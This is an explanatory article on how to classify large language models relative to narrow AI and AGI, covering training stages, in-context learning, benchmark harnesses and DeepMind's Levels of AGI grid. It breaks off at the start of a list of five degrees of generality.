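# How large language models should be classified relative to narrow machine learning and general intelligence

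## Narrow machine learning, general intelligence and language models

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most of the software agents that now write code or carry out office work. Developers first train them to predict text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Artificial intelligence researchers already distinguished narrow systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most AI systems have been narrow, meaning that their developers built and tested them for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Such a system counts as narrow however well it performs. AGI is a system with broad cognitive ability, though researchers disagree on how broad and how able it must be. Language models do not fit neatly into either category, because their first training has a single objective, like that of a narrow system, yet people use them for an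 open-ended range of work.

### The narrow system and its usual test

A spam filter is a typical narrow system. Its input is always an email and its output is always one of two labels. To make a filter, a developer collects emails that people have already labelled, sets some aside, and uses a learning algorithm to adjust the filter until its answers fit the rest. The single measure of success is the share of the set-aside emails that the filter labels correctly.

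*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this test. Labelled examples (x, y), here an email and its correct label, come from a distribution D, which can be imagined as an endless stream of mail that the collection samples. The developer draws a training set and a test set independently from D, fits a function f(x) to the training set, and scores it on the test set. Because both sets come from D, any correlation that held in training, such as one between a certain phrase and spam, will also hold in the test. The test score is then a reasonable estimate of how the filter will do on further mail from D.

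The test results also give a margin of error for the estimate. If a filter mislabels 2 per cent of 10,000 test emails, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), about 0.14 percentage points, so the true error rate very probably lies between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. This holds only while new mail comes from the same source, D, as the test emails. Once spammers change their wording, it no longer does, and the old score is not a reliable estimate of the filter's current error rate.

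A chess engine has a fixed input (a position), a fixed output (a legal move) and a fixed measure of success (games won). In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call chess programs like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a prime example of narrow AI because they cannot apply their ability to any unrelated problem. They add that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera.

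AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, is harder to classify. It reached a very high standard at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classifies it as narrow AI because it reached that standard by playing more than five million games against itself, not by carrying skill from one game to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the training method was fairly general but each trained network was narrow. Deep Blue belongs in the same category, even though engineers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand and AlphaZero learned its own, because "narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how it acquired the ability.

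### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and automated military production could set off an arms race. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not be conscious. Gubrud was concerned that machines able to run a mine or plan a battle would replace people, whose fatigue and refusal to follow orders limit arms production.

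The term entered AI research separately. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) credit the term to Goertzel, Legg and Voss himself.

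They also explain why the group wanted a new word. When John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, it meant machines that think and learn the way people do. This turned out to be much harder than McCarthy expected, and over the following decades the field turned to solving one type of problem at a time. Voss and Jovanović object to this loss of ambition, and they also argue that the intelligence at work in a narrow project belongs to the programmer, who finds a clever route to a particular goal, while the finished program has little of its own.

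The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a similar history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, with Deep Blue as the sort of project that provoked the reaction. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, even though many of the "narrow" goals later helped to advance machine intelligence.

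The term was chosen partly by elimination. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the makers of chess computers as strong as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure, though Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general.

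The people who adopted the term largely agreed on what they were reacting against, but agreed less on what would count as success. Goertzel reports in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that AGI still has no broadly accepted precise definition, and the AGI Society, a researchers' association, finds in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there is no generally accepted empirical test for it.

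Most definitions now in use belong to one of three families:

- **Breadth of tasks.** General intelligence means being able to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat as a matter of degree.
- **Match with human abilities.** The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in the wording that Scientific American quotes.
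- **Speed of learning.** The foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests defines AGI, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

A machine could satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a machine with enough practised skills might do most paid work but still be slow to learn anything new.

### What a large language model is

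A language model works on text that a program has split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the size of this list as about 128,000 for SmolLM3, a small open model. The network takes in the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

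The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares this with the Olmo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which have 1 billion to 32 billion.

The weights start out random, and pretraining gives them their first useful values. The network predicts the next token at each point in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the passage.

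Few leading developers publish how much data they use for training, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model stage by stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage, used 100 billion tokens of more specialised data. The model was then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, so that it could handle long documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places midtraining between pretraining and later training in the amount of computing it requires. At this point developers have a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

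Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to instructions. Developers train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its output. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because a computer can verify the result.

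*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts 45 billion tokens of post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining figure. This share does not measure post-training's importance. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. The stages also overlap, since the Olmo 3 team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's training data.

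The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. A user sets a new task by describing it in the prompt, or by giving a few examples there, which researchers call in-context learning.

Developers cannot evaluate a large language model the way they evaluate a spam filter. They can hold back some text from training and measure how well the model predicts it, and the score fairly estimates how well it will predict similar text. But users give the model tasks such as summarising contracts and repairing programs, and the score does not directly estimate success at these. Developers also cannot sample in advance from everything people will ask. They rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and each benchmark covers only part of what the model may have to do.

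### Breadth and performance level

People tend to conflate breadth and performance level when they argue about whether a machine is "general". Breadth is the range of tasks it can do, and performance level is how well it does each of them, usually in comparison with people. Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) separates the two properties with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. GPT-2 could attempt a summary, a translation or a short story, but most of its attempts were poor.

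No single scale of intelligence can sensibly place both the calculator and GPT-2. This matters for the debate over AGI because people partly disagree about which property the term refers to. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", which is a claim about breadth. That claim would not satisfy someone who reserves the term for systems with expert performance. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a graded scale that scores breadth and performance separately.

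Breadth is hard to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them all into one number is arbitrary. The calculator and GPT-2 are easy to tell apart by breadth, but closer comparisons will depend on which list of tasks one uses.

### The model and the system around it

People usually use a language model through a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness also controls what information carries over from one request to the next. A benchmark tests the model and harness together.

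The harness can change a score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of its model GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a running summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with no change to the model's weights.

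The same gap appeared in September with GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize scored at 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. With those features and the reasoning setting at maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9 per cent as the model's score. TNW objects that the score came from an assembled system, whereas the product on sale is a model.

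Both harnesses are reasonable, so neither score is definitive. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every developer's model, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that its models train and run with their reasoning kept, so a test without it measures a set-up that hardly anyone uses. The memory features are also open to any developer who buys access. Someone who classifies by human parity on these games could therefore put the system with those features above parity and the model in the standard harness below it.

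People can also credit one model with another's abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then formalised and checked it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised it. The AGI Society notes that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily Astra's.

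Two questions remain about large language models. The first is which category fits them, and the answer may depend on the definition used and on whether one is classifying a model or a system. The second is what difference it makes that training produced their behaviour and no programmer wrote it, which is what people mean when they describe such models as grown. Answering the first question will not settle the second, since Deep Blue and AlphaZero were both narrow even though they were made in quite different ways.

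## How one training objective produces many abilities

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token in web pages, yet the model could attempt many other tasks. How the training algorithm scores a prediction helps explain why.

### The next-token loss

The score at each point in a training passage depends only on p, the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that point is −log p, using the natural logarithm, and training lowers the average over all N tokens:

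loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes the loss as a sum instead of an average, but the same weights minimise both. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The weights with the lowest loss therefore make the training text most probable.

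*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ..." as an example. If the network gives "sun" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. A confident mistake produces a much higher loss, such as 6.91 when the network gives "sun" a probability of 0.001. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

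The formula contains nothing about astronomy, but the network cannot reliably predict "sun" without some trace of the fact. Other passages require other abilities. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that a network must add to predict what follows "17 + 34 =" and summarise to predict what follows "In summary". In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues report finding translations scattered through the model's training pages. In one, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says it sounds better in French, and a network with no French could only guess the next word, "parfum".

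Radford and colleagues also give a more formal reason why this should work. Developers train a dedicated translation system to minimise the same −log p, but only over the tokens of the translations. The language-model loss includes those tokens and all the others, so weights that predict every token as well as possible also predict the translations as well as possible. This holds only for the best possible weights, which real training does not reach. In early experiments, the team found that large enough networks did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with direct supervision.

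A network can also lower its loss by memorising, for example by storing "51" as the continuation of "17 + 34 =" without learning a method for adding. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and most of their sums seldom appear in text, so a general method lowers the loss in more places than stored answers do. Training sometimes finds such a method. The forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* cites evidence that small networks trained on binary and modular addition learn fully general algorithms, though it accepts that language models often rely on rote memory or shallow patterns. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) notes that weights may encode a memorised answer or a method that saves work across many tasks, and that only the method helps with a new question.

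### Setting a task in the prompt

A spam filter estimates p(output | input), the probability of each label given the email. The task isn't in the expression because the developer fixed it before training. Radford and colleagues write that a system that does many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). Some earlier researchers gave such systems a separate component for each task, but in a language model the task can be part of the text.

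A user who wants a French translation can write a few lines, each with an English sentence, an equals sign and the French version, and then end with a new English sentence and an equals sign. In pages with this layout, a French version usually comes next, so the network gives a high probability to a token that could begin one, and then to tokens that continue it. If the user replaces the translations with questions and answers, the same weights produce an answer. The network retains nothing of either task once the prompt is gone.

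GPT-2 translated French into English poorly. With the equals-sign format, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had removed non-English pages from its training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier projects had used.

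GPT-2 did better at answering questions about a document. It scored 55 on the CoQA test, where people score about 89, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 training examples those systems relied on. Some of this performance came from crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. To get summaries, the team added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that introduces a short version, after each article. The score fell by 6.4 points without it, so the phrase helped prompt the model to summarize. Even with the phrase, the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

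A year later OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On the trivia test TriviaQA it scored 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent. The last score was the best by any system that didn't look things up, including systems trained for the test. Larger models in the series tended to gain more from examples than smaller ones.

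Trivia answers might be in the training data, so Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to be there. In one, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It recovered 66.9 per cent of the words when given 100 examples. Its scores on such puzzles fell by half or more with a single example, and it could rarely solve them with only an instruction. It never learned to reverse the letters of a word. The team also defined nonsense words and asked for sentences using them. After being told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote of people who "screeghed at each other". The sentence was awkward, but the past tense was plausible.

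### How in-context learning works inside the network

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that appeared in its pretraining data. If it can only recognise tasks, its abilities are limited to the tasks in that data. The main explanations of in-context learning tend to support different answers.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Xie and colleagues with the idea that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities as evidence arrives. On this account the prompt is evidence about which task is under way, and the network's prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

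p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | prompt, task) × p(task | prompt)

If two candidate tasks start out equally likely and each example is ten times as probable under one as under the other, the odds after three examples are 1,000 to 1, and the prediction depends almost entirely on the favoured task. The network's output can follow this formula even if the network doesn't compute these quantities explicitly. The tasks in the sum come from pretraining, so this account describes how the network recognises a task it has already learned.

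Another account compares the prompt to a small amount of extra training. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts from attention, the operation that lets a transformer (the network design behind these models) draw on earlier tokens. A gradient-descent step on a simple linear layer changes its response to an input q by a sum of the form Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · q), where each past example xᵢ contributes a correction eᵢ weighted by the example's similarity to q. A simplified form of attention also adds a sum over earlier items, weighted by their similarity to the current one, so examples in a prompt could act like a temporary change to the model's weights. Dai and colleagues found that in-context learning and further training affected GPT models in similar ways on real tasks.

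*When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that other researchers have constructed, by hand, a single attention layer that carries out exactly one step of gradient descent. This proves only that a transformer could work this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questions whether pretraining on ordinary text produces such a mechanism.

The most direct evidence comes from research that looks for the parts of the network responsible for particular abilities. Attention heads are the small units that perform attention. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Ada Quill" appeared earlier in a story and "Ada" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quill". This works even for names that never occurred in training, because the rule depends on repetition rather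 than on any particular word.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during training just as in-context learning sharply improves. In 2025 Crosbie and Shutova disabled the strongest induction heads, and performance dropped significantly on both language and abstract pattern tasks, which suggests the timing was not a coincidence.

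Copying alone cannot explain how a model translates a new sentence into French, because the translation is not in the prompt. Other heads carry a compact representation of the task, which researchers call a function vector. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads and found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads. Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. The Pythia models in the study have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

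Researchers have not settled on one account, but some are compatible. The Bayesian account describes what the network computes, while the work on attention heads describes which parts compute it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) connects the copying heads to n-grams, the short word sequences that older language models counted, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) examines how separate examples contribute to a function vector. GPT-3's results on word puzzles still suggest that it does more than recognize tasks from its training data, though Brown and colleagues could not rule out that the data contained something similar.

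### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining can only make a model's output more like existing text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks removes this limit because it rewards any attempt whose answer a checking program accepts, even if nobody has ever written down the steps that led to the answer. OpenAI used this method to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to work through a long chain of thought (intermediate text that breaks a problem into steps) before replying.

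Small error rates compound over long chains of steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and each is right 95 per cent of the time, all 20 are right in only 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, this rises to 82 per cent. Training that rewards the final answer therefore favours both more reliable steps and going back to catch mistakes.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined the reasoning chains of R1, an open Chinese model trained this way. In them, R1 usually defines the problem, works out a first solution, reconsiders it one or more times and then answers. Longer reasoning did not always help. Correct chains tended to be shorter than incorrect ones, and R1 could not monitor how long it had been reasoning.

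Some of these gains reach tasks outside the training set, which matters for judging breadth. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models outside mathematics and programming, on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance and repeated old combinations less often than conventional language models, though it explored less effectively than people or o1. But R1 differs from the conventional models in more than its reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference in performance.

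Developers' spending suggests, though not conclusively, that skills learned through reinforcement learning spread only to a limited extent. Sunehag cites a February 2026 report from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks. If practice in a few environments improved everything, developers would have less reason to keep building more, but they may also want many environments because variety helps a skill to spread. The evidence best supports the view that reinforcement learning improves step-by-step work beyond the exact tasks practised. There is much weaker evidence that this improvement extends to work whose results no program can check. Later training can also change behaviour in ways developers did not intend.

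### The argument that a language model only predicts text

Predicting text is a single objective, but it can produce many abilities because the text contains examples of a great many tasks. A sceptic can argue that a language model is as narrow as a chess engine because each was trained for one objective. This confuses what the training algorithm optimises with what the finished system can do. The two coincided for Deep Blue, since winning at chess was both its goal and its only ability. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, similarly says that language models, like landmark systems such as AlphaGo, had one purpose, but that their training opened up a vast range of uses.

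Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would also give a way to solve every other problem in the class. On this view, a system that has mastered language can be asked to do anything that language can describe. Musser notes that people don't work this way, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave them able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

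Agüera y Arcas had set out the argument more fully in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. They argue that a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if it can do only the tasks its engineers envisaged. They count language models as general because in-context learning extends their range from tasks seen in training to tasks that someone can describe. Their example is asking a model for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They limit the claim to information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in language, and whose results can be measured. Marcus (2023) rejected their conclusion about AGI within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

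The case that language models are broad does not depend on that conclusion, or on language being "AGI-complete" in any strict sense. Nobody has proved that it is, and a proof would apply only to a system that had fully mastered language. Real models have only a fairly low average loss, and rare things have little effect on an average. Suppose one kind of puzzle accounts for one token in a million. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 on those tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.000002. Getting better at common tasks lowers it far more, so one would expect a model to attempt nearly everything but do unusual things worse.

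### How the objective shows in a model's errors

McCoy and colleagues tested this expectation on 11 simple tasks with five models, including GPT-4. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare, though no harder to decode. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but under 3 per cent with any other shift. A person who understood the method for one shift could presumably use it for all of them.

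The probability of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the cipher text, and the second measures how common that sentence is in general. In one test, the correct answer said that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose its reading of the cipher gave odds of 5 to 1 for "chanted", while ordinary text gave odds of 100 to 1 for "changed". Multiplying the two factors would then give odds of 20 to 1 for "changed". A conventional decoding program would rule out "changed", so the word's frequency would make no difference.

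Reasoning training reduced these effects in o1 without removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on several of the same tasks. Earlier models had been much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9 and 100 per cent on the two versions. OpenAI has not published o1's training tasks, but they probably did not focus on second-letter acronyms, so the result is some evidence that gains from reasoning training spread to other tasks. On shift ciphers, accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The rare version of a task could also take more work, and o1 used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones despite the nearly equal scores.

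Much stronger models have replaced o1 since that test, so its scores don't show how well current models perform. The pattern may still hold, because it appeared in every model tested and pretraining still comes first. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models cannot do them. They also observed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code.

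The results therefore give limited support to the sceptic. GPT-4 usually failed at the rare ciphers, but it could attempt them, whereas a narrow system cannot attempt a task outside its range. The training objective thus affects performance level more than breadth. But a model that fails at nearly every shift except the three popular ones has not learned shift ciphers in general, and a list of its abilities should name those three shifts instead of the whole family.

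### Whether developers assemble the breadth piece by piece

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, raises a different objection in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Ng agrees that training on the public web made language models far more general than earlier systems, but argues that progress became piecemeal once developers had used most of that text. To improve a model in a niche of medicine or finance, they find or generate data for that niche, then clean it and remove duplicates. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. A person generalises much further from far less text and practice.

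If this explained all of a language model's abilities, the model would be a very large collection of narrow skills, and by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's own standard it would still be narrow. One can test this with tasks that nobody prepared the model for. GPT-2 translated some French after its developers had tried to keep French out of its training data, and GPT-3 learned word puzzles that its testers had just devised. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that models can generalise beyond prepared tasks, although its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles. Ng himself accepts that models generalise to a limited degree, and expects this to combine with piecemeal improvements to keep progress rapid.

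Ng's account explains performance levels better than it explains breadth. Pretraining and in-context learning let a model attempt a task in an obscure programming language, and targeted data may make those attempts good enough to use. His comparison with people also concerns how much data and practice an ability takes, and a system that needed an enormous amount of both can still acquire a wide range of abilities.

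## Classification by range of tasks, in research and in law

To measure a language model's breadth, someone has to decide which tasks to count and how well the model must do each one. Researchers and lawmakers have made these choices differently. Researchers mainly wanted to track progress towards AGI, while lawmakers needed to know which companies had to follow a set of rules.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

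In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an influential grid that classifies systems by breadth and performance. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Most of the performance levels compare the system with people.

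| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
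| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues made these placements themselves. A later revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but left the general column empty above level 1. The revision's assessment of language models is still dated September 2023, so the empty cells do not reflect the models of 2026.

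The word "skilled" makes the thresholds much harder to reach. Above level 1, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would rank a model's English writing against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose 5 per cent of adults can program, and a model programs better than 40 per cent of them. The model then programs better than 97 per cent of all adults but is still below the Competent level.

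A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify what proportion counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities also vary across tasks. Under a 90 per cent rule, a model at the 99th percentile on 80 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th on the rest would be Emerging AGI. A model at the 55th percentile on 95 of the tasks would be Competent AGI, even though the first model is far better at most of the tasks.

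The grid leaves out several criteria that other definitions of AGI include. A system's classification does not depend on how it works internally, whether it is conscious, or whether it controls a robot. It also does not depend on whether the system is in use, because legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system out of the workplace. Autonomy has a separate scale, since people may choose to keep even a very capable system under close control.

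Morris and colleagues can place rival definitions of AGI on the same grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI. Shane Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do is closest to Competent AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is closest to Exceptional AGI. Some people who disagree about whether AGI exists may have different levels in mind.

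### Four systems on the grid

Calculator software is at level 0 in the narrow column, although its performance alone would put it at level 5, since nobody can match it at arithmetic. Level 0 means "No AI", so that row sorts systems by the kind of technology they are. This is hard to reconcile with Morris and colleagues' first principle, that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it.

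AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, does one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists, so they classify it as Superhuman Narrow AI.

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and work that depends on getting facts right. Because a system's general level depends on its performance at most tasks, they classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI. They also listed leading language models as Competent narrow AI for the tasks these models did well. They call all their placements approximate, because a firm classification would need a standard benchmark and none existed.

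The benchmark still did not exist in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is DeepMind's plan for scoring systems on each ability separately. It judges existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as learning and social cognition.

GPT-6 Astra clearly belongs in the general column, but its level is hard to determine because the grid requires percentiles of people, and the reported scores are shares of tasks solved. The AGI Society lists the scores that OpenAI reported in September 2026. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line. The Terminal-Bench score would pass the Competent threshold if the median skilled adult scored 40 per cent, but not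 if the median were 80.

"Somewhat better than an unskilled human" clearly understates Astra's ability in mathematics, but its reliability is less impressive. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for days on jobs that span several occupations. But the length of the tasks it can complete independently falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Huxiu also notes that Astra invented its own notation in unfamiliar settings but could not carry it over to later tasks. Both findings matter for the grid because Morris and colleagues do not count unreliable abilities and treat learning new skills as essential. But skilled adults also fail at some long tasks, and the comparison is incomplete without their success rate.

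DeepMind researchers still do not call current models Competent AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-generated mathematics from autumn 2026 and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". It defines Competent AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, without the word "skilled", so current models fall short even of what appears to be an easier standard. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave the same verdict in early 2026. One reason was that models could not manage tasks longer than a couple of days, a limit that no longer holds, according to Huxiu's account of Astra.

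Emerging AGI is still the best-supported classification for Astra, mainly because nobody has shown that it is Competent at nearly everything. The label gives little information about how well Astra does any particular task.

The thresholds may also rise over time because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, better technology improves human performance. A model might beat half of programmers who work alone but not half of those who use the model. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in such comparisons should have AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a car that has modern safety features.

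### Five degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on the grid but argue that generality is not a yes-or-no property. Anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They propose five degrees, above a null value for something that can do no task at all:

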